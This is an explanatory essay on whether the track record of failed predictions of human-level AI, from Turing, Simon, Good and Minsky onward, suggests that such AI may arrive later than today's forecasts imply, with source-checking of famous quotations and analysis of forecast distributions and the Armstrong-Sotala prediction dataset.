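# Past predictions of human-level AI as evidence that it may arrive late

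## The argument from failed predictions and the terms it needs

Human-level AI is a machine that can do the intellectual work people do about as well as they can. Researchers have been predicting its arrival since the 1950s, and many of their predicted dates have passed. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in 1967 that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". By 1997, about a generation later, the computer Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion, but no machine could do most human intellectual work.

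Muehlhauser (2016), who traced Minsky's sentence and many others back to their sources for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, describes the lesson people often draw from such misses: the field has repeatedly over-hyped itself, so today's projections are probably over-optimistic too. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) draws a weaker lesson, citing the "underwhelming track record" of AI forecasters as a reason for uncertainty about dates. The argument therefore needs separate terms for expecting AI later than forecasters do and for being less sure of any date.

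### Distributions and their tails

A timeline is a forecast of when human-level AI will arrive. The simplest kind is a single year, while a distribution spreads probability over many years and can include some probability of "never". The median date of a distribution is the year by which it gives a 50% chance of arrival, and its right tail is the part covering late arrival, usually after 2050. The figures below are invented. Each entry is the chance that human-level AI has arrived by the end of the year in the first column.

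| Year | Forecast A | Forecast B (A moved ten years later) | Forecast C (A with a fatter tail) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 0% | 25% |
| 2035 | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 2040 | 68% | 25% | 58% |
| 2045 | 80% | 50% | 63% |
| 2050 | 88% | 68% | 68% |
| 2060 | 95% | 88% | 75% |
| 2070 | 98% | 95% | 80% |

Forecasters A and C would give the same answer if asked for a single year, because both have a median of 2035. But A gives a 5% chance of arrival after 2060, and C gives 25%. B's median is ten years later, yet B gives only a 12% chance of arrival after 2060, about half of C's figure. B also rules out arrival before 2036, while C gives a 25% chance of arrival by 2030. A government worried about a surprise would treat B and C very differently, even though both give a 68% chance of arrival by 2050.

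A tail is fatter the more slowly the remaining probability falls. In A, the chance that human-level AI has still not arrived is 32% at the end of 2040, then 12%, 5% and 2% at the ends of the next three decades. Each decade removes roughly three-fifths of what was left, so the decline is exponential. In C, the chances at the same dates are 42%, 32%, 25% and 20%. The three decades remove 24%, 22% and 20% of what was left, so the decline is slower than exponential.

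The same difference appears in the hazard rate, which is the chance that the event happens in the next year, given that it has not happened yet. After 2040 the hazard rate stays near 9% in A. In C it starts below 3% and gradually falls, as it would for a forecaster who took each further year of waiting as a sign that the problem is harder than it looked.

Forecasters can also widen a forecast at both ends. In *How We're Predicting AI*, a conference talk about the failed record, Armstrong (2012) begged the audience to increase their uncertainty. A listener asked whether that meant expecting AI later. Armstrong said the uncertainty should grow "in both directions", since a crucial insight might arrive tomorrow, and gave an 80% range of 5 to 100 years. The widening is still lopsided, because a forecaster in 2026 with a median of 2035 has nine years over which to spread the early half of the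 probability and no limit for the late half.

Published forecasts tend to have that skewed shape. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord reproduces one from Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for early dates. It peaks in 2028, has its median in 2030, and has an 80% interval running from 2027 to beyond 2050. Ord complains that listeners hear "2030" and treat the forecast as discredited once 2030 passes. But even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will see the median date pass without the event half the time. One miss like Minsky's therefore proves little, and the case against forecasters needs many misses in the same direction.

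### The argument in four steps

People who think the misses do add up can put their case like this:

1. Past predictions of human-level AI were mostly too early.
2. Present forecasters resemble past ones.
3. So present forecasts are probably too early.
4. So late arrival deserves more probability than those forecasts give it.

This argument uses the outside view, which means forecasting from how similar cases turned out, without a model of the case at hand. The inside view starts from such a model, for instance one based on trends in computing power and benchmark scores. A forecaster can combine the two by building a forecast from trends and then correcting it for the way earlier forecasts went wrong.

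Objections to step 1 concern the record of predictions. Muehlhauser examined a collection of 65 individual forecasts and found that about 70% came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a tight-knit circle of 1990s futurists, and the people whom one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. Sceptics in the early decades may have had less reason to publish a date. In a 1972 survey of the field, 42% of the 67 computer scientists who answered put adult human-level systems more than fifty years away, which was correct on almost any threshold. Some famous failed predictions are also doubtful. Patrick Grady's *Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions* includes a 1970 magazine quotation in which Minsky promises a machine of average human intelligence within eight years, but Minsky denied having said it, and Muehlhauser gives several reasons to distrust the article. Because the archive collects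 only failures, it also can't show how often predictions fail.

Step 2, the resemblance between past and present forecasters, is the most disputed. A habit of reasoning that Armstrong described in the 2012 talk supports it. Some things, such as a film, arrive if enough people work on them for long enough, and past cases show roughly how long that takes. Other things depend on an insight, whose timing is far harder to predict. Armstrong argued that many AI predictions extrapolate computing power and assume that intelligence will follow, without accounting for the insight it requires. A 2026 forecast that relies on hardware trends is open to the same criticism. The paper that accompanied the talk, Armstrong and Sotala's *How We’re Predicting AI* (2012), also found that experts and non-experts alike most often put AI 15 to 25 years ahead. Its other well-known result, that expert predictions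 are indistinguishable from those of non-experts, came from a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016) identified the error in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The Google DeepMind paper repeated the result nine years later.

The recent record counts against the resemblance. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that most had predicted too little. Superforecasters, the people with the best records on geopolitical questions, were among those who predicted the slowest progress, and only the leaders of AI companies had been somewhat too optimistic. According to Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, experts in an older set of forecasts predicted six milestones too early and six too late. If the old bias was towards early dates, these forecasters do not share it.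 The reply is that their forecasts concerned narrower milestones, mostly a few years away, and someone can underestimate next year's benchmark scores and still predict human-level AI too early.

Other critics accept both premises and question step 3, the inference that today's forecasts are too early. Today's forecasters know about Minsky's predictions, and Muehlhauser reads the histories as showing that most AI researchers had begun to guard against over-optimism by the mid-1970s. A reader who adds ten years to today's forecasts may therefore be correcting for a bias that the forecasters have already allowed for. The old misses are also consistent with an early arrival. If human-level AI comes in 2030, every 1960s prediction of an earlier date was too early, but a forecast made today of 2030 is right. Today's methods can't be checked directly either. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting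 and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), lists the lack of resolved forecasts, meaning those that can already be scored, among the field's main weaknesses.

The difference between moving a forecast and fattening its tail matters at step 4. Suppose present forecasts run ten years early. Correcting for that turns A into B and raises the chance of arrival after 2060 from 5% to 12%. Raising it to 25% without moving the median requires a further reason to think that progress could stall for decades. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) offers one in *Does until it doesn’t and doesn’t until it does*. Steam power transformed industry and transport for nearly two centuries and then, around 1900, stopped being the best answer to new problems. Neural networks and reinforcement learning (training by reward) may reach their limits in the same way, and Brooks argues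 that new technologies take decades of work to become practical. This is also an outside view, but it draws on the history of technologies rather than the history of predictions. Brooks does not claim to know when the current methods will reach their limits or how far they can go first, so his essay supports a fatter tail but is a poor reason to predict any particular delay.

### What counts as arrival

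Scoring a prediction of human-level AI requires a threshold, and in 2026 people disagree about whether machines have already crossed it. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that current large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are generally intelligent by reasonable standards. Erika Johnson of UC San Diego summarises their three tiers of evidence, from lowest to highest, as adequate conversation, expert performance such as olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem solving, and revolutionary scientific discovery. Chen and colleagues hold that the models meet the first two and that few humans meet the third.

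They also concede, in a passage in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, that there is no "bright line" test and that any exact threshold is arbitrary. The philosopher Tim Maudlin replied there that a large enough look-up table could give the right typed answers with no intelligence at all. This is a serious objection to a claim about what intelligence is, but it matters much less to a timeline, because a look-up table that could do people's intellectual work would upend the economy just as much.

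In September 2026 the dispute moved from journals to company announcements. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had opened "the AGI era", and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that AGI had arrived. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is the industry's usual name for something close to human-level AI. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition, test or threshold, and that no generally accepted test exists. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney, said there would surely be trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. The researchers interviewed in Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* disagree just as much. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI came with the first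 large language models, while Joscha Bach says a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet first.

Ord thinks the boundary is unavoidably blurry, and compares it to hikers climbing into a cloud, who can't say at which step they entered it. The Forethought essay therefore sets its own threshold by consequences, counting AI as transformative once it could take over from humanity if its aims were wrong, has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or has doubled the pace of technological progress.

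The choice of threshold for human-level AI can move a predicted date further than any correction for past optimism. Sarma and colleagues report that AI researchers in one survey gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and of 2116, 69 years later, for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to put the machines to work.

The threshold for human-level AI also affects how wrong the old predictions were. If the models of the mid-2020s qualify, Minsky's prediction was off by less than thirty years, and a late arrival is no longer possible. His error is still growing if only civilisation-wide effects qualify. The four-step argument goes wrong when someone scores the old predictions against a demanding threshold and then applies the correction to a forecast that uses an easier threshold.

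### Who needs to know the tail

The chance of late arrival matters most to people who are dividing money or working years between AI and causes that take a long time to produce results. Ord gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years, so a book that needs five years to have its effect keeps roughly 80% of the value it would otherwise have. Founding a research field takes longer, and some causes take decades. Suppose a donor's programme would produce results in 2060 and would be pointless if human-level AI came first. Forecasts A and C have the same median, but the programme has a 5% chance of mattering under A and a 25% chance under C, which makes the gift worth five times as much under C.

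## Establishing what forecasters said between 1950 and 2000

The claim that past predictions were mostly too early depends on what forecasters wrote, but most people know the old forecasts only from lists of quotations. Muehlhauser often found discrepancies when he compared secondary accounts with the originals. Checking a prediction takes more patience than expertise. The checker has to find the original text, read the pages around the famous sentence, and record what the author claimed and by what date before judging whether it happened. Statistics about past predictions, such as those Armstrong and Sotala drew from a database of 95, are only as reliable as the checking of each entry.

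### Turing's fifty years

The British mathematician Alan Turing made the earliest of the famous forecasts. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and has to work out which is which. He believed that in about fifty years a computer with a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits would play so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of choosing correctly after five minutes. This forecast is narrower than a prediction that machines would think by 2000.

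A machine meets Turing's 1950 forecast if it fools interrogators in at least 30% of five-minute imitation games. There is no good evidence that any program did so by 2000. In 2014, a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy convinced 33% of the judges at a contest that it was human, though the persona gave it an excuse for bad grammar and ignorance.

Controlled experiments came a decade later. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, found that people took OpenAI's GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time after five minutes. Participants talked to one partner at a time, so they could not compare the machine with a person directly. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, restored Turing's third player by having each interrogator talk to a person and a machine at once and then choose the human. When the experimenters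 told GPT-4.5 to act like an introverted young person who uses slang, interrogators chose it over the real person 73% of the time. Without the persona it still won 36% of its games, enough to meet Turing's forecast of 30%. ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, won 23%, which was close enough to Turing's mark to show that the mark was not very high.

In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin (2025) set no time limit on the conversations, and only one participant mistook the language model for the person. This is a good reason to doubt that the model could pass for human under real scrutiny, but it isn't evidence against Turing's forecast, which was about five-minute games. That forecast came true between 14 and 25 years late, depending on whether the 2014 contest counts.

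Turing was much more cautious about a harder version of the game. His last recorded statements on it come from a 1952 BBC radio broadcast, according to IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*. The mathematician Max Newman suggested it would be a long time before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred, and Turing agreed, saying "at least 100 years". So he expected machines to pass a weak test around 2000 and a strong one no earlier than 2052, though they may pass the strong one sooner.

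Turing's fifty-year forecast does not really belong in a record of human-level AI predictions. In an introduction to a reprint of Turing, the philosopher Jack Copeland points out that Turing offered success in the imitation game as a criterion for thinking, never as a definition of it. The criterion was also stricter than the forecast. To meet it, a computer had to fool interrogators as often as a man pretending to be a woman would, whereas Turing forecast only that interrogators would go wrong 30% of the time.

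Turing estimated that the game would require a billion binary digits of storage, or about 125 megabytes. Computers commonly had that much memory by 2000, as he had forecast, but nobody knew how to make a machine of that size play the game. The method that eventually worked needed far more storage. The open model LLaMa-3.1-405B, which won 56% of its games with the persona, has 405 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At 16 bits each, they take up about 6,500 times the storage Turing allowed.

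Turing also expected that by the end of the century one could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". Many people would have disputed that machines think in 2000, and some still would in 2026.

### Simon's chess champion and "any work that a man can do"

Herbert Simon, a founder of AI who later won the Nobel prize in economics, gave a banquet address to operations researchers in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957. He wrote the printed version, *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), with his colleague Allen Newell. That text is a more reliable source than even a contemporary's memory of the talk. A chess expert whose recollections appear in Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* remembers laughing at its prediction about chess, but dates the talk to 1956.

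Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints long extracts from Herbert Simon's 1957 forecasts. Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion unless the rules barred it, would discover and prove an important new theorem, and would write music that critics found aesthetically valuable. He also predicted that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or qualitative statements. The chess prediction is the easiest to score. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline. Whether the theorem and music predictions have come true depends on what counts as important or valuable.

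Simon had little evidence. He cited a program that could tell the letter O from the letter A, another that proved theorems, one that played a fair game of checkers and several that knew the rudiments of chess, and he warned his audience that successful examples were "still very few". The chess prediction also meant more to researchers then than it does now. According to a 1983 history that Muehlhauser quotes, young AI scientists believed that whoever understood great chess playing would understand the core of human intellectual behaviour. They would have seen a computer champion as a sign that general intelligence was near, but the computer that eventually became champion could only play chess.

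Simon came closest to predicting human-level AI elsewhere in the talk, when he said that "in a visible future" the range of problems machines could handle would match the range to which people had applied their minds. He gave no date for this, though a reader who sees it next to the four predictions will naturally assume that their ten-year deadline applies. Muehlhauser finds Simon's meaning unclear, but the surrounding text suggests that he was thinking of decades rather than centuries. The chess prediction is recorded as a failure, but this one can't be scored because it has no date.

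Simon also famously predicted that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". AGIRecord's *simon-1965*, an entry in an online list of failed AI predictions, dates this to 1965 and gives 1985 as the predicted arrival. Simon wrote it in 1960, in an essay on whether machines would manage the corporation, so the twenty years ended in 1980. The error probably comes from his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation*, which, according to the publisher's description of *Expert systems and artificial intelligence in decision support systems*, includes the essay.

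The sentences around the quotation matter more than its date. Simon's sentence begins with "Technologically", and the next one begins with "Economically" and explains that people would keep their comparative advantage in several kinds of work. Comparative advantage is the economic principle that a job should go to whoever gives up least by doing it, even if someone else does it better. Suppose a machine can process 1,000 invoices or repair two boilers in a day, and a person can process 10 invoices or repair one boiler. The machine is better at both jobs, but it gives up 500 invoices for each boiler it repairs, while a person gives up only 10. As long as machines are scarce or expensive, people should repair the boilers.

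Simon used this reasoning to describe the jobs people would still have. They would work in rough and changeable physical surroundings, solve some of the less routine problems, provide services face to face, and spend more of their time maintaining the systems that did the rest. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, quotes another passage of the essay, in which Simon lists the brain as "a flexible general-purpose problem-solving device" among the strengths people had kept. The distinction was familiar at the time. *What have computers to do with management?* (1959), a RAND Corporation paper, argued that as programming problems diminished, the choice between person and computer would depend less on feasibility and more on economic consequences.

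In context, Simon was forecasting that machines could do any job at some price, but that people would keep many jobs because using machines would cost too much. This is much weaker than a forecast that machines would take over human intellectual work by 1980. Langlois thinks the essay's predictions about work "hold up remarkably well".

Even in context, it seems fairest to say that Simon was wrong about the technology and largely right about the division of labour. Comparative advantage decides who should do a job when both a person and a machine can do it, and in 1980 there were many jobs that no machine could do at any price.

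### Good's dates and error bars

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, is unusual among the early forecasters because he returned to the question several times and gave ranges. Muehlhauser quotes four of his forecasts. In 1959 Good guessed that a "really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which gives a range from about 1972 to 1989, with 1979 in the middle.

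Good's 1979 estimate assumed that people would build the machine within the next hundred years, by 2059, which he thought "odds on", meaning more likely than not. Suppose "odds on" meant 60%, and the range of 1972 to 1989 held the middle two-thirds of that 60%. Then five-sixths of it, or 50% in all, lay before 1989. On this reading, Good's median date was 1989, ten years later than the date a compiler of forecasts would record, and he gave a 40% chance to arrival after 2059 or never. Early optimists who stated their uncertainty could therefore allow a large chance of late arrival.

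In 1962 Good gave 1978 as the date for human-level AI and the explosion in science that would follow it. He reasoned that evolution had taken billions of years to produce animals and only a million to produce humans, so the hard part was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the potential of a human baby would cost many times more, and one with the potential of a baby Newton only slightly more than that. People could then educate it and ask it to design its own successor. Good estimated the cost at $10^(8.7 ± 1), or about $500 million, with a range from $50 million to $5 billion.

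In his best-known paper, from 1965, Good wrote that it is "more probable than not" that someone will build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. This threshold is well above human-level AI, since such a machine would far surpass every intellectual activity of the cleverest person. Good held this view at about the same time as he forecast 1978, so although the paper came out three years after that forecast, it does not show that he put his date back by two decades. flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* quotes his note on the text, which explains that he based the paper on talks from October 1962 and January 1963 and finished the first draft in April 1963. The two views are compatible, because someone can have a best guess of 1978 and still put the chance by 2000 at better than even.

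The abstract of Good (1970), *Some future social repercussions of computers*, mentions only "a few decades", but Muehlhauser found that the text gives a date of about 1994, plus or minus ten years. That central date was sixteen years later than the one Good gave in 1962. By the end of 2004, the new range had also passed. Good gave ranges and revised them, as forecasters should, but the ranges were still too narrow.

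### Minsky and the *Life* article

Marvin Minsky's 1967 prediction that AI would be solved "within a generation" holds up better under the check than any of Simon's. Just before it, he explains that a solution would leave few compartments of intellect outside the machine's reach, which is close to human-level AI. If a generation is 25 to 30 years, the deadline fell between 1992 and 1997. The prediction comes from Minsky's own book, and he doesn't qualify it in the surrounding text.

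Minsky had been more careful six years earlier. In 1961, when he was 33, he said, "Within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence." His death in 2016 could be taken as the deadline for this prediction. But he said only that machines "may" surpass us, which can be true even if they didn't, so the remark is better evidence of his mood than of his timeline. He added that he believed Simon and his colleagues shared the view, which means that their forecasts do not count as independent opinions.

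The most quotable prediction of the period, and the least trustworthy, is the 1970 magazine quotation in Grady's archive. It comes from the journalist Brad Darrach's profile of the Stanford robot Shakey for *Life*. Darrach reported that Minsky had told him "with quiet certitude" to expect a machine with average human intelligence in "from three to eight years". He also quoted Minsky as saying that the machine would reach genius level within months, and that its powers would be incalculable a few months after that.

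Minsky denied the prediction in a long rebuttal. He wrote it when the article appeared, before the deadline passed in 1978, so he can't have been motivated by embarrassment over a missed date. Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach at Stanford, also complained that many of the direct quotations were imaginary or out of context. Darrach had described the robot Shakey hurrying from office to office, although Raphael's group was changing computer systems throughout his visit and demonstrated nothing. According to a later historian, Shakey could barely manage straight corridors. The article also misspells Shakey's name throughout and calls Alan Turing "Ronald".

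The complaints also call for caution, because they come from Minsky and his colleagues and Muehlhauser did not find the rebuttal itself. Minsky later recalled that in those years he agreed with his colleague John McCarthy, who said an intelligent machine would take from four to four hundred years. But the earliest evidence Muehlhauser could find of Minsky endorsing that line dates from 1981, and the earliest of McCarthy saying anything like it from 1977. Nobody can now establish what Minsky expected in 1970. The quotation should be recorded as disputed and left out of any count or average. So should Darrach's report that other researchers asked for fifteen years, because it depends on the same reporter.

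### What the rest of the field expected

Most early publications on AI contain no timeline, and Simon, Good and Minsky seem to have been more optimistic than their colleagues. In 1973 the British AI researcher Donald Michie published the 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. Of these, 27% expected adult human-level systems within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years. (The total is 101% because of rounding.) The median answer therefore fell between 1992 and 2022. The respondents do not seem to have stated their confidence, so each answer is a single guess. Muehlhauser knows of no other expert survey on the question until 2005.

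A few prominent people argued openly against the optimists. John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, began a 1961 panel discussion by admitting that he was no expert on computers. McCarthy told him that his picture of the field was "almost completely false" because it ignored progress. Minsky then offered some bets. He thought an IBM 704 could read printed letters faster than a person if it were properly programmed. He also thought it possible, though he doubted it, that a 704 with more memory could match human intelligence in fairly broad areas. A 2015 smartphone is nearly three million times faster than a 704. Pierce, who died in 2002, called these "nice bets" but asked how long they would take to settle and whether he would be alive to see it.

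Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, was on the same panel and had more sympathy with the optimists. He accepted that a computer could in principle imitate a brain, but said that the imitation might be extremely slow and would require a complete description of the brain, which nobody had. He thought pattern recognition and translation might need a different type of computer, in which large groups of components performed each function together and no single component had a simple job. Such a machine, he thought, could be very difficult to invent. Today's neural networks similarly spread their functions over many components, although they run on conventional digital hardware.

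In 1963 Shannon described AI research as wildcatting, with "many dry holes, a few gushers, but mostly unfinished drilling". He expected remarkable advances within ten or twenty years from heuristic programming, the rule-of-thumb approach that Simon favoured, but little from simulated neurons in that time. He thought machines that might take over were "a long way in the future", if they came at all. Like Simon's "visible future", this forecast has no date and could hardly have failed. Shannon's judgement looks good because he correctly identified what was missing.

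The most detailed criticism came from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for RAND. Dreyfus argued that the field's main projects had each succeeded early on simple cases and then run into unexpected difficulty, and that researchers had no grounds for treating the early success as a first step towards general intelligence. He thought that people handle ambiguity and pick out what matters in ways that the programs of the day could not reproduce. Some historians describe Dreyfus as badly misinformed, while others say he was right on many points but unhelpful in tone. Muehlhauser expected to agree with the first group, but after reading the original he concluded that the criticisms were largely correct and for roughly the right reasons. He does find the language careless, because Dreyfus often calls something impossible for a digital computer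 when he means impossible with the programming methods of the 1960s.

Other doubters had worse arguments. In 1961 the librarian Mortimer Taube argued that machine intelligence was impossible because of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any sufficiently powerful logical system leaves some statements undecided. Turing had answered this objection in 1950, writing that the theorem limits any particular machine but that nobody had proved human minds are free of similar limits. A sceptic who relied on Taube's argument would have correctly predicted that human-level AI would not arrive in the next few decades, but only by luck.

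Muehlhauser guesses that with fewer than 15 hours of study at the time, spent mostly with people like Simon and Minsky, he might well have shared their excitement. After more than 40 hours, he would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce, especially once Dreyfus's report was available. He made this guess in 2016 and admits that hindsight makes it hard to trust. But Pierce resisted the optimists in 1961, without the benefit of hindsight. The early record is therefore much stronger evidence against a small group of confident experts than against everyone who was thinking about AI.

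### The boom of the 1980s

Popular histories often treat the 1980s as a repeat of the same mistake. The AI industry did grow, from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988, mainly because of expert systems, which are programs that apply a specialist's rules to one narrow kind of task. One system, R1, configured computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation and was saving the company about $40 million a year by 1986. The chemical company DuPont had 100 expert systems in use and another 500 in development.

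Muehlhauser leans towards thinking that the excitement was about these products rather than human-level AI. The collection of individual forecasts he examined has only three from between 1971 and 1992, none of which has much to do with expert systems. Press articles were more cautious than their headlines. A 1982 article in *Fortune* opened with the question of whether researchers were on the threshold of a breakthrough, but most of it was about how hard it was to make even simple programs work. Two years later, Minsky and the AI researcher Roger Schank told the magazine that most expert systems relied on twenty-year-old techniques that cheaper computers had made practical. Researchers introduced the phrase "AI winter" at a 1984 panel, near the peak of the boom, to warn about what inflated expectations could lead to.

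Very few dated predictions of human-level AI survive from the 1980s, so it is hard to count the decade as another wave of failed predictions. The failures of that decade were mostly failures of business plans. The best evidence for such a wave is Japan's Fifth Generation project, which the government announced in 1981 as a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. Its goals sounded general, and other countries started their own programmes in response.

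### Forecasting from computing power

The roboticist Hans Moravec made two of the three forecasts from the quiet years, and the AI scientist David Waltz made the third. Both used a method that dominated the rest of the century. They estimated how much computing the human brain does, extended the trend in hardware to find when machines could do as much, and used that date as a guide to when AI might arrive.

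In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec estimated the computation that the retina performs, scaled it up to the whole brain and got about 10 trillion operations per second. He predicted that if prices kept falling as they had, a $10 million supercomputer would reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer would reach it by 2030. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), the inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated the brain's speed by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second on each connection, which gives 20 million billion calculations per second. He expected a $1,000 computer to match that by about 2020, and a machine to pass the Turing test by 2029.

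Kurzweil's estimate of the computing needed to match a human brain was 2,000 times Moravec's. If computing per dollar doubles every 18 months, closing that gap takes 11 doublings, or about 16 years. Kurzweil's date for a $1,000 machine that met his estimate was nevertheless ten years earlier than Moravec's, because he assumed that growth would speed up. The assumption about growth affected the date more than the estimate of the brain did. A graphics card that cost less than $1,000 in 2020 could perform about 20 trillion operations per second, which met Moravec's estimate a decade early but was only a thousandth of Kurzweil's.

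The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge relied on the same hardware trend in his 1993 essay *The coming technological singularity* to predict when greater-than-human intelligence would be created. A critic had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising results within thirty years for the past thirty years, so Vinge gave calendar years, writing that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

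These forecasts leave out the step from hardware to intelligence, the omission Armstrong criticised in his 2012 talk. But readers can check each assumption separately, which is impossible with a sentence like Minsky's. *New Paper*, an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the abstract of a 2014 study in which Kaj Sotala and colleagues examined five famous pieces of writing about AI, including Dreyfus's criticism and Kurzweil's book. The study found that expert judgement on AI timelines was poor and that models were better. It is too early to call this group of forecasters wrong, because Vinge's and Kurzweil's deadlines have not yet passed.

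### The predictions with their scores

The table gives the outcomes as they stood in December 2026.

| Speaker | Year | Claim | Date named | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing | 1950 | Machine fools interrogators in 30% of five-minute games | About 2000 | Came true 14 to 25 years late |
| Turing | 1952 | Machine stands a chance with no questions barred | 2052 or later | Date not reached |
| Simon | 1957 | Computer is world chess champion | 1967 | Came true in 1997 |
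| Simon | 1957 | Machines handle the full range of human problems | None ("visible future") | Can't be scored |
| Good | 1959 | "Really useful artificial brain", if built within 100 years | 1972 to 1989 | Missed |
| Simon | 1960 | Machines technically capable of any human work | 1980 | Missed, though his forecast about jobs did well |
| Minsky | 1961 | Machines "may" surpass human general intelligence | Within "our lifetime" | Too hedged to score |
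| Good | 1962 | Machine that starts an explosion in science | 1978 | Missed |
| Good | 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine, "more probable than not" | By 2000 | Missed |
| Minsky | 1967 | Problem of AI "substantially solved" | About 1992 to 1997 | Missed |
| Good | 1970 | Ultraintelligent machine | 1984 to 2004 | Missed |
| Minsky, according to *Life* | 1970 | Machine with average human intelligence | 1973 to 1978 | Disputed quotation |
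| Moravec | 1988 | Computing power of a brain for $1,000 | 2030 | Came true about ten years early |
| Vinge | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | Date not reached |
| Kurzweil | 1999 | Machine passes the Turing test | 2029 | Date not reached; disputed whether machines already have |

Six entries from reliable texts predict AI at or above human level by a date that has now passed. All six predictions were too early. The last deadline passed in 2004, before there was any serious case that machines had reached human level, so the choice of definition for human level affects only how far off they were. However, only three men made the six predictions, and Good made four of them.

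## Measuring how far ahead predictions fall

Six missed predictions by three men are too few to show how AI forecasters in general behave. The old joke that human-level AI is always twenty years away is a broader claim, and testing it requires the predicted wait for many predictions, which is the number of years between when each prediction was made and the date it names. Calculating this wait doesn't require knowing when human-level AI will arrive, so predictions whose dates are still in the future count too.

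The best-known attempt to measure this is a 2012 paper by Armstrong and Sotala. It uses 257 predictions about AI that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute (later MIRI) collected from the literature from 1950 onwards. They defined "prediction" broadly, and only 95 of the entries gave a date for something like human-level AI.

### Reducing each prediction to one year

The 95 entries came in different forms. Some forecasters gave a range, some gave a year with a probability, and some dated a machine well above human level or slightly below it. Armstrong went through the list and assigned each entry a single "median" year, using these rules:

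- For a range, he took the midpoint and rounded down.
- For a year with a 50% likelihood, he took that year.
- For a group of experts, he took the answer of the median expert.
- If the forecaster dated only a weaker or stronger machine than human-level AI, he used that date unchanged. The list had few of either kind, in roughly equal numbers.

Converting vague phrases into dates required judgement. "Within thirty years" can mean a date thirty years away, or a range whose midpoint is fifteen years away. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, which describes a later revision of the same collection, gives the example of one person who says "in about 100 years" and another who says "within about 100 years". They probably mean much the same thing, but using the midpoint for the second could put their dates fifty years apart.

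How far ahead a prediction falls can depend a lot on which passage the reader uses. In the abstract of his 1993 essay *The coming technological singularity*, Vinge wrote that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist "within thirty years". In the body he gave the range 2005 to 2030, whose midpoint, rounded down, is 2017. The predicted wait can therefore be 30 years or 24, and only the 24-year wait fits the joke.

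Armstrong published the spreadsheet and his rules in *AI timeline prediction data*, which lets readers check his choices. He invited them to choose their criteria first, then make their own estimates from a copy without his. The spreadsheet includes his own 2007 prediction that AI would arrive 200 years later, in 2207. He counted it as a non-expert prediction and said he no longer stood by it.

### How popular "twenty years" was

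Armstrong and Sotala divided the 95 predictions into 62 by experts and 33 by non-experts. The most common range in both groups was 16 to 25 years ahead, with 21 of the expert predictions (34%) and 13 of the non-expert predictions (39%).

Experts most often predicted that human-level AI was about twenty years away, but two-thirds of their predictions named a date less than 16 or more than 25 years away. Individual experts often differed by fifty years, and seven of the 95 predictions were for dates after 2100.

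The 34% is also a rough figure. The 62 predictions are not a random sample of expert opinion, and even if they were, sampling error would leave the true share anywhere between about 22% and 46%. Armstrong also started with the folk claim that predictions fall 20 to 30 years ahead, then found that 15 to 25 years matched the data better. A range chosen to fit the data will look more popular than one fixed beforehand. Armstrong and Sotala call the result weak evidence that experts prefer dates about twenty years away.

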